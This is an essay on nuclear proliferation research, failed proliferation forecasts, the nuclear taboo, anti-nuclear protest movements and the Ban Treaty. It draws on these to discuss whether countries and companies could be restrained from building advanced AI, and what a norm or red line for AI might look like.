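Later researchers have tried to explain when a threat leads a country to build a bomb. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) classifies each country by the threat it faced, its strength relative to its enemies and the protection it got from allies. Monteiro and Debs argue that a weak country with no ally may be unable to build a bomb even if it badly wants one, because an enemy can attack before the bomb is finished. They also argue that a country whose ally reliably protects it has little need for one. Gartzke and Kroenig likewise report that security guarantees reduce the incentive to build.

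Pressure from an ally can also persuade a state to give up the bomb. Miller, quoted in The Dish's *Our War Against Nuclear War* (2014), finds that India, Japan, Taiwan and Australia all moved towards a bomb after China's test, and that American pressure helped to stop all of them except India. The United States then made sanctions automatic, which he thinks deterred countries that depended on the United States. Counting only the cases where sanctions were imposed can make them look useless, because a government that fears sanctions gives up before they are imposed.

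Some scholars explain the decision to seek nuclear weapons by looking at individual leaders. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), Jacques Hymans argues that most leaders are wary of going nuclear, and that those who do it combine fear of a particular enemy with great pride in their own nation. His examples include Atal Bihari Vajpayee, who ordered India's 1998 tests within weeks of becoming prime minister. The theory is difficult to test without inferring a leader's beliefs from the decision itself, but Vajpayee's party had already said in its manifesto that it would exercise the nuclear option. Way and Weeks (2012) emphasise the type of government. They argue that dictators who rule personally have stronger motives to seek the bomb, including their own survival, and fewer people who can stop them. Gaddafi and Saddam Hussein both fit this description.

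### What the statistics can show

Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, collected data on about 150 countries from 1945 to 2000 and divided the path to a bomb into exploring, pursuing and acquiring. They used hazard models, which estimate how a country's circumstances change its chance of taking the next step in a given year. Countries were more likely to move towards a bomb if they faced external threats, lacked a great-power ally and had little foreign trade. Economic development also mattered, since very poor countries could not afford a programme.

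Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke studied nuclear weapons programmes separately from possession of the weapons. They found that security threats and technical ability helped explain which states started a programme. NPT members were less likely to start one, though this may be partly because countries that wanted a bomb did not join.

These results depend on judgements about what counts as a programme. Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*, leave out Australia and Egypt, for example, although both showed interest in the bomb. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, complain that researchers rarely check whether other start and end dates would change their findings. They add that the studies overlook prestige and bureaucratic power, which are hard to measure. Because only ten countries have built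 a bomb, reclassifying one of them would shift any percentage based on that group by ten points.

Prediction is also difficult because so few countries start weapons programmes that even an impressive model would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that three of 150 countries will start a programme in the next ten years, and that a model identifies 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the others. It would flag about 17 countries, and 14 or 15 of those would be false alarms.

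### Scoring the forecasts

On 21 March 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear states in the 1970s. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009) collects this and many other forecasts.

| Forecast | Countries expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| National Planning Association, 1960 | 12 able to make bombs within five years | Two of them, France and China, had bombs by 1965 |
| Robert McNamara, February 1963 | At least eight new nuclear powers within ten years | China and Israel by 1973, and later India and South Africa |
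| Kennedy, March 1963 | 15 to 25 nuclear states in the 1970s | Seven by 1979, counting India |
| Leonard Beaton, 1966 | Up to 32 potential nuclear states by 1995 | Eight with weapons in 1995 |
| CIA, 1975 | Ten more with the potential and the incentive | Pakistan and South Africa |

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. American intelligence agencies generally forecast their spread better than outside experts did, at least until the mid-1960s. In 1957 the agencies thought that Canada, France and Sweden could build a bomb within ten years, but noted that Canada was the least interested. In 1966 they named India as the only country in a position to build one in the next several years.

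Forecasters did worse on the timing of individual programmes. They expected the Soviet bomb later than it came. In 1962 they thought a Chinese test might come several years after 1963, and they expected China to use plutonium. China tested in October 1964 with highly enriched uranium, which the CIA had not expected to be ready before 1966. Hardly anyone foresaw India's tests in 1998, and inspectors had missed most of Iraq's programme before 1991. Belgium and Switzerland were easy to list as possible nuclear states because their reactors and engineers were in plain view, but the governments that most wanted a bomb had the best reasons to hide their work.

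The forecast totals were too high partly because forecasters assumed that countries able to build a bomb intended to build one. The National Planning Association ranked countries mainly by industry and technical skill. In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey wrote that no country had yet "resisted the temptation" once it was able to build a bomb. Only three or four countries had built one by then, which was little evidence for a general rule. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, blames a view of history, shared by American experts and officials, in which nuclear weapons naturally spread and policy can only slow their spread.

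The warnings also led governments to act. Kennedy, quoted by Logan, said there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 "unless we are successful", and American officials spent the following years negotiating the NPT and reassuring and threatening allies. Miller therefore argues that the fear of nuclear dominoes, like the fear of reactors, may have been a self-defeating prophecy. This explains Taiwan and South Korea well, because Washington stopped their programmes. It explains much less about Belgium or Canada, which were on the lists only because they had the technology.

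### The debate among American allies

Arms Control Wonk's *Predicting Proliferation* (2009) argued that the record did not support dire predictions of a proliferation cascade, especially for countries with close ties to the United States. Allies now doubt those ties. De Gaulle asked in 1959 whether future American presidents would risk their own cities for Berlin, Brussels and Paris, and other Europeans have asked much the same since Trump returned to office in 2025. In March 2025 Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that Poland should look at options involving nuclear weapons. In polls, about three-quarters of South Koreans say they want their country to have its own nuclear weapons.

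France has offered other European states a substitute for American protection. President Macron's "forward deterrence" policy of March 2026 is meant to strengthen their security, according to Perry World House. South Korea and Japan have no such second protector nearby. Farago warns Washington not to assume that norms or democratic government will keep threatened allies from seeking the ability to build a bomb quickly.

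The statistical studies give some reason to expect restraint, because these countries depend heavily on trade and South Korea imports the fuel for its reactors. No American ally has announced a weapons programme, and the forecasting record is a reason not to assume that those able to start one will. But most of that record comes from years when the United States both protected its allies and objected to their building bombs. If it stopped doing either, past restraint would be a weaker guide.

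AI could also enable more countries to build a bomb. Allison and Herzog argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) that general-purpose models may replace some of the scarce expertise a programme needs, so governments once put off by the difficulty might reconsider. Those governments would still have to obtain fissile material.

### Would countries or companies forgo advanced AI?

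Most countries that could build nuclear weapons decided not to, but this precedent is less encouraging for restraint in AI than it might seem, because bombs, unlike AI, earn no money. Sagan explains that in Argentina and Brazil, banks and exporters who wanted access to foreign markets supported the civilian governments that abandoned the nuclear programmes. The same kinds of businesses now want AI, so a government that gave it up would lose their support. Still, several of the inducements that worked on nuclear programmes have some AI equivalent.

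| Nuclear inducement | AI equivalent | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Protection by an ally | Use of an ally's best models and AI defences | Useful for smaller allies, if they trust the supplier |
| Threat of losing trade, loans or reactor fuel | Loss of chips and cloud services | Strong on countries that import them, weak on the United States and China |
| Money for dismantling | Compensation for companies and a share of the profits for other countries | Very expensive |
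| Good standing as an NPT member | None yet | Having AI companies brings prestige, and doing without them brings none |
| Confidence that rivals are also abstaining | Monitoring of chips and training runs | Depends partly on tools that engineers have yet to develop |

The United States gave Ukraine several hundred million dollars in aid for disarmament in the 1990s, about as much as xAI probably spent on computing for one training run. Paying a leading AI developer to stop would cost far more, because the payment would have to replace many years of the profits its investors expect.

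Many countries and companies already rent a frontier model instead of building one, much as some American allies rely on American nuclear weapons instead of building their own. But protecting South Korea costs the United States money, whereas each new customer helps an AI company pay for its next model. Renting may keep the number of frontier developers small without slowing any of them down.

A company would find it difficult to give up only the dangerous abilities, because they are hard to separate from the profitable ones. Allison and Herzog point out that developers have commercial reasons to make models good at mathematics, coding and science. Companies have sometimes restricted who can use a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. That reduces misuse, but the company has still built the model and can use what it learned to build a better one.

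Domestic politics may be the most useful of Sagan's explanations here. He describes weapons scientists who encouraged fear of foreign threats and found allies in the armed forces and parliament. AI executives who warn about China while asking for contracts or lighter rules have a similar interest, though their warnings may still be true. Officials should check such claims independently, as Indian ministers needed to check Bhabha's cost estimates.

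Companies are easier to restrain than countries in one respect, because Washington or Beijing could stop them by passing and enforcing a law, without offering any inducement. But each government would give up tax revenue, growth and military power, and would want to know that the other was doing the same. Forecasters in the 1960s wrongly assumed that countries able to build a bomb would do so. It is much safer to assume that those able to build AI will do so, because there is so much money to be made.

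## The norm against nuclear use, protest movements and the Ban Treaty

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although nuclear-armed countries have fought, and sometimes lost, wars against enemies that had none. Fear of nuclear retaliation does not explain their restraint in those wars very well. Some scholars think a moral norm has also held leaders back, and many people who want limits on AI hope to create a similar one.

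### Tannenwald's case for a taboo

In *The Nuclear Taboo*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (1999) defines the taboo as a belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong. She claims that nobody can explain the record of non-use without the taboo, but not that the taboo explains most of it. Deterrence does not explain why Britain did not use nuclear weapons in the Falklands war, why the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan rather than use them, or why Argentina dared to attack a nuclear power.

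In 1950, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had practical objections to using the bomb in Korea. They had few bombs to spare, saw few good targets and feared that a disappointing result would make the weapon less frightening. But Tannenwald notes that officers who wanted to use the bomb generally found good targets and those who opposed it did not, so moral views may have influenced the military advice.

President Eisenhower took office in 1953 with more than a thousand atomic bombs and wanted to treat them as ordinary weapons. He agreed with his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that they had to destroy "the tabu which surrounds the use of atomic weapons". Dulles said that world opinion made it impossible to use one at present. They said this in secret meetings of the National Security Council, so they were not bluffing. In May 1953 the council approved a plan to attack China with atomic weapons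 if the Korean peace talks failed. The taboo made Eisenhower hesitate, but it might not have stopped him if China had not accepted terms a few weeks later.

Vietnam is better evidence of a norm against nuclear use. McGeorge Bundy, who advised Kennedy and Johnson, later said that small nuclear weapons could have destroyed ports, bridges and railways, possibly with fewer deaths than the actual war caused. He also said that fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation played very little part in the decision not to use them. Officials did worry about a wider war with China, but several also thought nuclear use was simply wrong. Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at RAND, offered State Department planners designs that used a nuclear explosion only to propel metal projectiles, so the damage at the target would be conventional. They rejected all of them, including one in which the explosion would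 take place inside the United States, so their objection cannot have been to the harm at the target.

In her 2007 book, also called *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald asks why the United States did not use a small nuclear weapon on Iraqi troops in the desert in 1991, when few civilians would have died and Iraq could not have replied in kind. This case is weaker evidence for a taboo than she suggests. Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, later wrote that his staff had studied the idea and found that seriously damaging a single dispersed division would take a considerable number of weapons. He had the study destroyed, which fits a taboo, but its conclusion also gave him an ordinary military reason not to use them.

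The recent wars with Iran may become a better test of the norm against nuclear use. Much of Iran's enriched uranium was probably too deep for conventional bombs to reach, and Iran had no nuclear weapons, yet neither the United States nor Israel used one. Nobody outside the two governments knows whether officials seriously considered it.

### Testing the taboo on the public

*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested whether ordinary Americans share the taboo on nuclear use. A representative sample read a mock news story about an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was trying to build a nuclear bomb. The United States could attack it with nuclear or conventional missiles, and either attack would kill about 1,000 civilians. When both had a 90% chance of success, about 19% of people preferred the nuclear attack. When the conventional attack had a 45% chance, a majority preferred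 the nuclear one. Those who objected to a nuclear attack mostly feared setting a precedent that other countries might follow.

Sagan and Valentino published a harsher test in 2017, modelled on Truman's choice in 1945. In their scenario, Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier and the United States invades. The president can march on Tehran, in which case 20,000 more Americans would die, or drop a nuclear bomb on Mashhad to force a surrender. About 56% of respondents preferred the bomb if it would kill 100,000 civilians, and 48% if it would kill two million. Nearly 60% said they would approve of the deadlier strike if the president ordered it. When the alternative was a negotiated peace, about 40% still chose the bomb.

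Support for killing 100,000 civilians was about 12 points higher with conventional bombs (67%) than with a nuclear weapon, so people had some aversion to the nuclear weapon itself. According to Washington Monthly, 84% of those who supported the nuclear strike held Iran's leaders morally responsible.

Other researchers have found that these answers change easily. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the Iran experiment in 2020, and support for nuclear use fell when they first asked people to think about the law and ethics of bombing civilians. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found that vivid information about the victims also reduced support. A real president would hear these arguments from allies, lawyers and newspapers. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which reports a series of online experiments with the Iran scenario, finds no general human attitude to nuclear use. Attitudes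 depended heavily on the context and the person, so it warns against assuming that leaders will refrain from using nuclear weapons in a deep crisis.

American planners have assumed since at least 1950 that foreigners would object to nuclear use more strongly than Americans would. Schwartz (2024) tested this assumption in the United States and India. Between 37% and 54% of respondents supported nuclear use, and support was no lower when an allied or partner country carried out the attack, according to Schwartz's summary in Lawfare. None of the imaginary targets had nuclear weapons.

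These experiments are stronger evidence against Dulles's beliefs about public opinion than against Tannenwald's claims about officials. Robert McNamara and his colleagues had years to think about nuclear war, whereas the people surveyed had a few minutes. But Eisenhower refrained from using nuclear weapons largely because he expected an outcry, and a president who had read these surveys might expect less of one. The norm therefore seems to depend heavily on officials and military officers, whom a president can replace.

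### What the protest movements changed

Tannenwald gives peace movements much of the credit for the taboo, which she says grew despite steady resistance from the US government. The movements' effect on particular policies is easier to check.

Of the protest movements, the one against fallout from nuclear tests had the clearest result, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and about 30 million Japanese signed petitions against such weapons. Volunteers in St Louis collected baby teeth, in which scientists found rising levels of radioactive strontium. In November 1961 an estimated 50,000 American women marched or stopped work in protest. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, later gave campaigners more credit for the treaty than he gave the government's arms control experts. The protests faded soon after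 the treaty ended most of the fallout.

The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), which began in 1958, wanted Britain to give up its bomb but never changed a government's policy. It did change the Labour Party's policy by winning a vote at the party's 1960 conference, but it lost the vote at the next one. Labour adopted a similar policy again in the 1980s, lost two elections with it and dropped it in 1989.

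The American Freeze movement asked both superpowers to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. Up to a million people marched in New York in June 1982, and that November the proposal won referendums in eight of the nine states that voted on it. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding version in 1983. President Reagan never agreed to a freeze, and he won 49 states in 1984. But he changed his language, telling protesters in April 1982 that he was with them and that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Three presidents repeated that sentence in Shenzhen this November.

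In October 1983 two to three million people in western Europe marched against new American missiles, which began to arrive the next month. The INF Treaty removed them a few years later. Reagan had offered in 1981 to cancel the missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own, partly to calm European opinion, and Gorbachev eventually accepted much the same terms. NATO governments argued that he did so only because they had ignored the protesters and deployed the missiles. The protests and the deployment may both have contributed to the treaty, since the protests helped to produce the offer and the deployment gave Moscow a reason to accept it.

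### The Ban Treaty

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of campaign groups, started in 2007 and copied the movement behind the 1997 landmine treaty. Sympathetic governments held three conferences on what nuclear weapons do to people, then negotiated a ban without the nuclear powers. In July 2017, 122 countries voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force in 2021. Members promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026).

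Campaigners did not expect the nuclear powers to sign early. They hoped a ban would make nuclear weapons shameful, so that banks would stop lending to their manufacturers, allies would refuse to host them and voters would grow uncomfortable with them. In The Astana Times' *UN Nuclear Ban Treaty Gets Majority of States on Board*, ICAN's director, Melissa Parke, argues that countries which keep or endorse nuclear arsenals are now a shrinking minority.

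The treaty has 75 members, and 26 more countries have signed but not ratified it, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Together they make up just over half the world's countries, but they include none of the nine nuclear-armed states and none of the allies that the United States protects with its nuclear weapons, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026). Nearly all the members had already promised under the NPT not to build a bomb. NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* reports that opponents fear the ban will deepen divisions and undermine the NPT. The NPT's recent failures, however, have had more to do with Ukraine, Iran and the nuclear powers.

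The Ban Treaty's first review conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Members adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). They agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. In the declaration, members attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and called on all other countries to join the treaty, according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026).

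Members of the Ban Treaty can help victims without the nuclear powers, but disarmament requires those powers to take part, and the treaty has not yet led any country to give up a warhead. The landmine treaty has also become a less encouraging precedent. Many countries outside it, including the United States, largely stopped laying mines, which suggested that stigma could influence non-members. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, decided to leave the landmine treaty. If frightened countries will take back landmines, it will be hard to shame the nuclear powers into giving up weapons they consider essential.

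### AI has no single forbidden act

The nuclear taboo forbids a single act that everyone would notice and whose horrors are already known. The harm from AI may be much less distinct, and it is hard to build a taboo against something that people encounter a little at a time. CISAC compares this harm with nuclear winter, a chain of uncertain disruptions to global systems, and gives disinformation and political polarisation as examples that have already begun.

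Campaigners and governments have suggested several narrower rules.

| Proposed rule | What would break it | Could outsiders tell? | Who would lose by obeying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans decide on nuclear launch | A launch that no person ordered | Probably only afterwards | Hardly anyone |
| Humans control other military decisions | Unclear, since quick approval of a machine's choice might count | Rarely | Armed forces that want speed |
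| No superintelligence until it is safe | Building a system that experts cannot yet define exactly | Partly, by monitoring chips | Leading AI companies and their governments |

The AI norm closest to the nuclear taboo is human control over launch decisions, because both concern the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) describes a growing international consensus on human control, but one without agreed definitions or any way to hold anyone to account. It recommends that the nuclear powers formally commit to human control and discuss automatic "firebreaks" that would stop AI systems from taking steps towards nuclear escalation. Austria, Mexico and ICAN held a meeting on the subject during the Ban Treaty conference, but the nuclear powers, which would have to act, have not joined the treaty.

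A person who gives the final order may still have little control. Asagiri (2026) reports in *From Nuclear Weapons to Artificial Intelligence, a New Test of Humanity's Restraint* that the AI researcher Tiziana Catarci made this point at a peace meeting in Assisi in October 2026, where she said that an operator can approve a machine's recommendation without understanding it or being able to challenge it. Tannenwald describes how a taboo against one kind of weapon can, as a side effect, protect others from criticism, as when the United States used no nuclear weapons in Vietnam but dropped an enormous tonnage of ordinary bombs. A rule against machines launching missiles could likewise make it seem safe to let machines choose the options that a president sees.

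The 2025 statement against superintelligence would restrict AI companies much more. It also calls for a taboo before any disaster, whereas the nuclear taboo developed after Hiroshima. An early taboo is possible, since dozens of countries outlawed human cloning before anyone had cloned a person, but few people expected to get rich from cloning. A developer could also approach superintelligence gradually, the same problem that critics found with MAIM's red line. It would be easier to tell when a developer had crossed a limit on training compute, but the public would probably not feel horror at a training run of 10^24 operations.

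In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, called on governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, governments have not done so.

### Polls and protests about AI

Many people say they would accept limits on AI. In a YouGov poll in January 2025, 60% of British adults supported a ban on developing AI smarter than humans. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute, which organised the superintelligence statement, polled 2,000 American adults and found that 64% thought superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe, or should never be built. Campaign groups commissioned both polls, and the answers may depend on the wording. But the Pew Research Center, which does not campaign on AI, also found in 2025 that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and only 10% were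 more excited than concerned. Finke notes that there is little data for most other countries.

Support in polls may not decide how people vote, as the nuclear Freeze campaign showed. Most Americans told pollsters they supported the Freeze, but many of them voted for Reagan because they cared more about other issues. AI campaigners have yet to show that many people will choose a candidate based on superintelligence policy.

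Protests against advanced AI have been far smaller than those against nuclear weapons. In September 2025 a few activists went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but neither company stopped developing new models. A London march in February 2026 drew a few hundred people.

Local campaigns against data centres have had far more measurable effect. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks them, estimated that they blocked or delayed $98 billion of American projects in the second quarter of 2025. Most of these campaigners worry about electricity bills, water and noise. They resemble the parents who feared strontium in their children's teeth more than they resemble the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, because the harm affects them directly and officials can remove it without giving up the technology. A company that loses one site can usually build at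 another, just as weapons designers kept testing underground after the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963.
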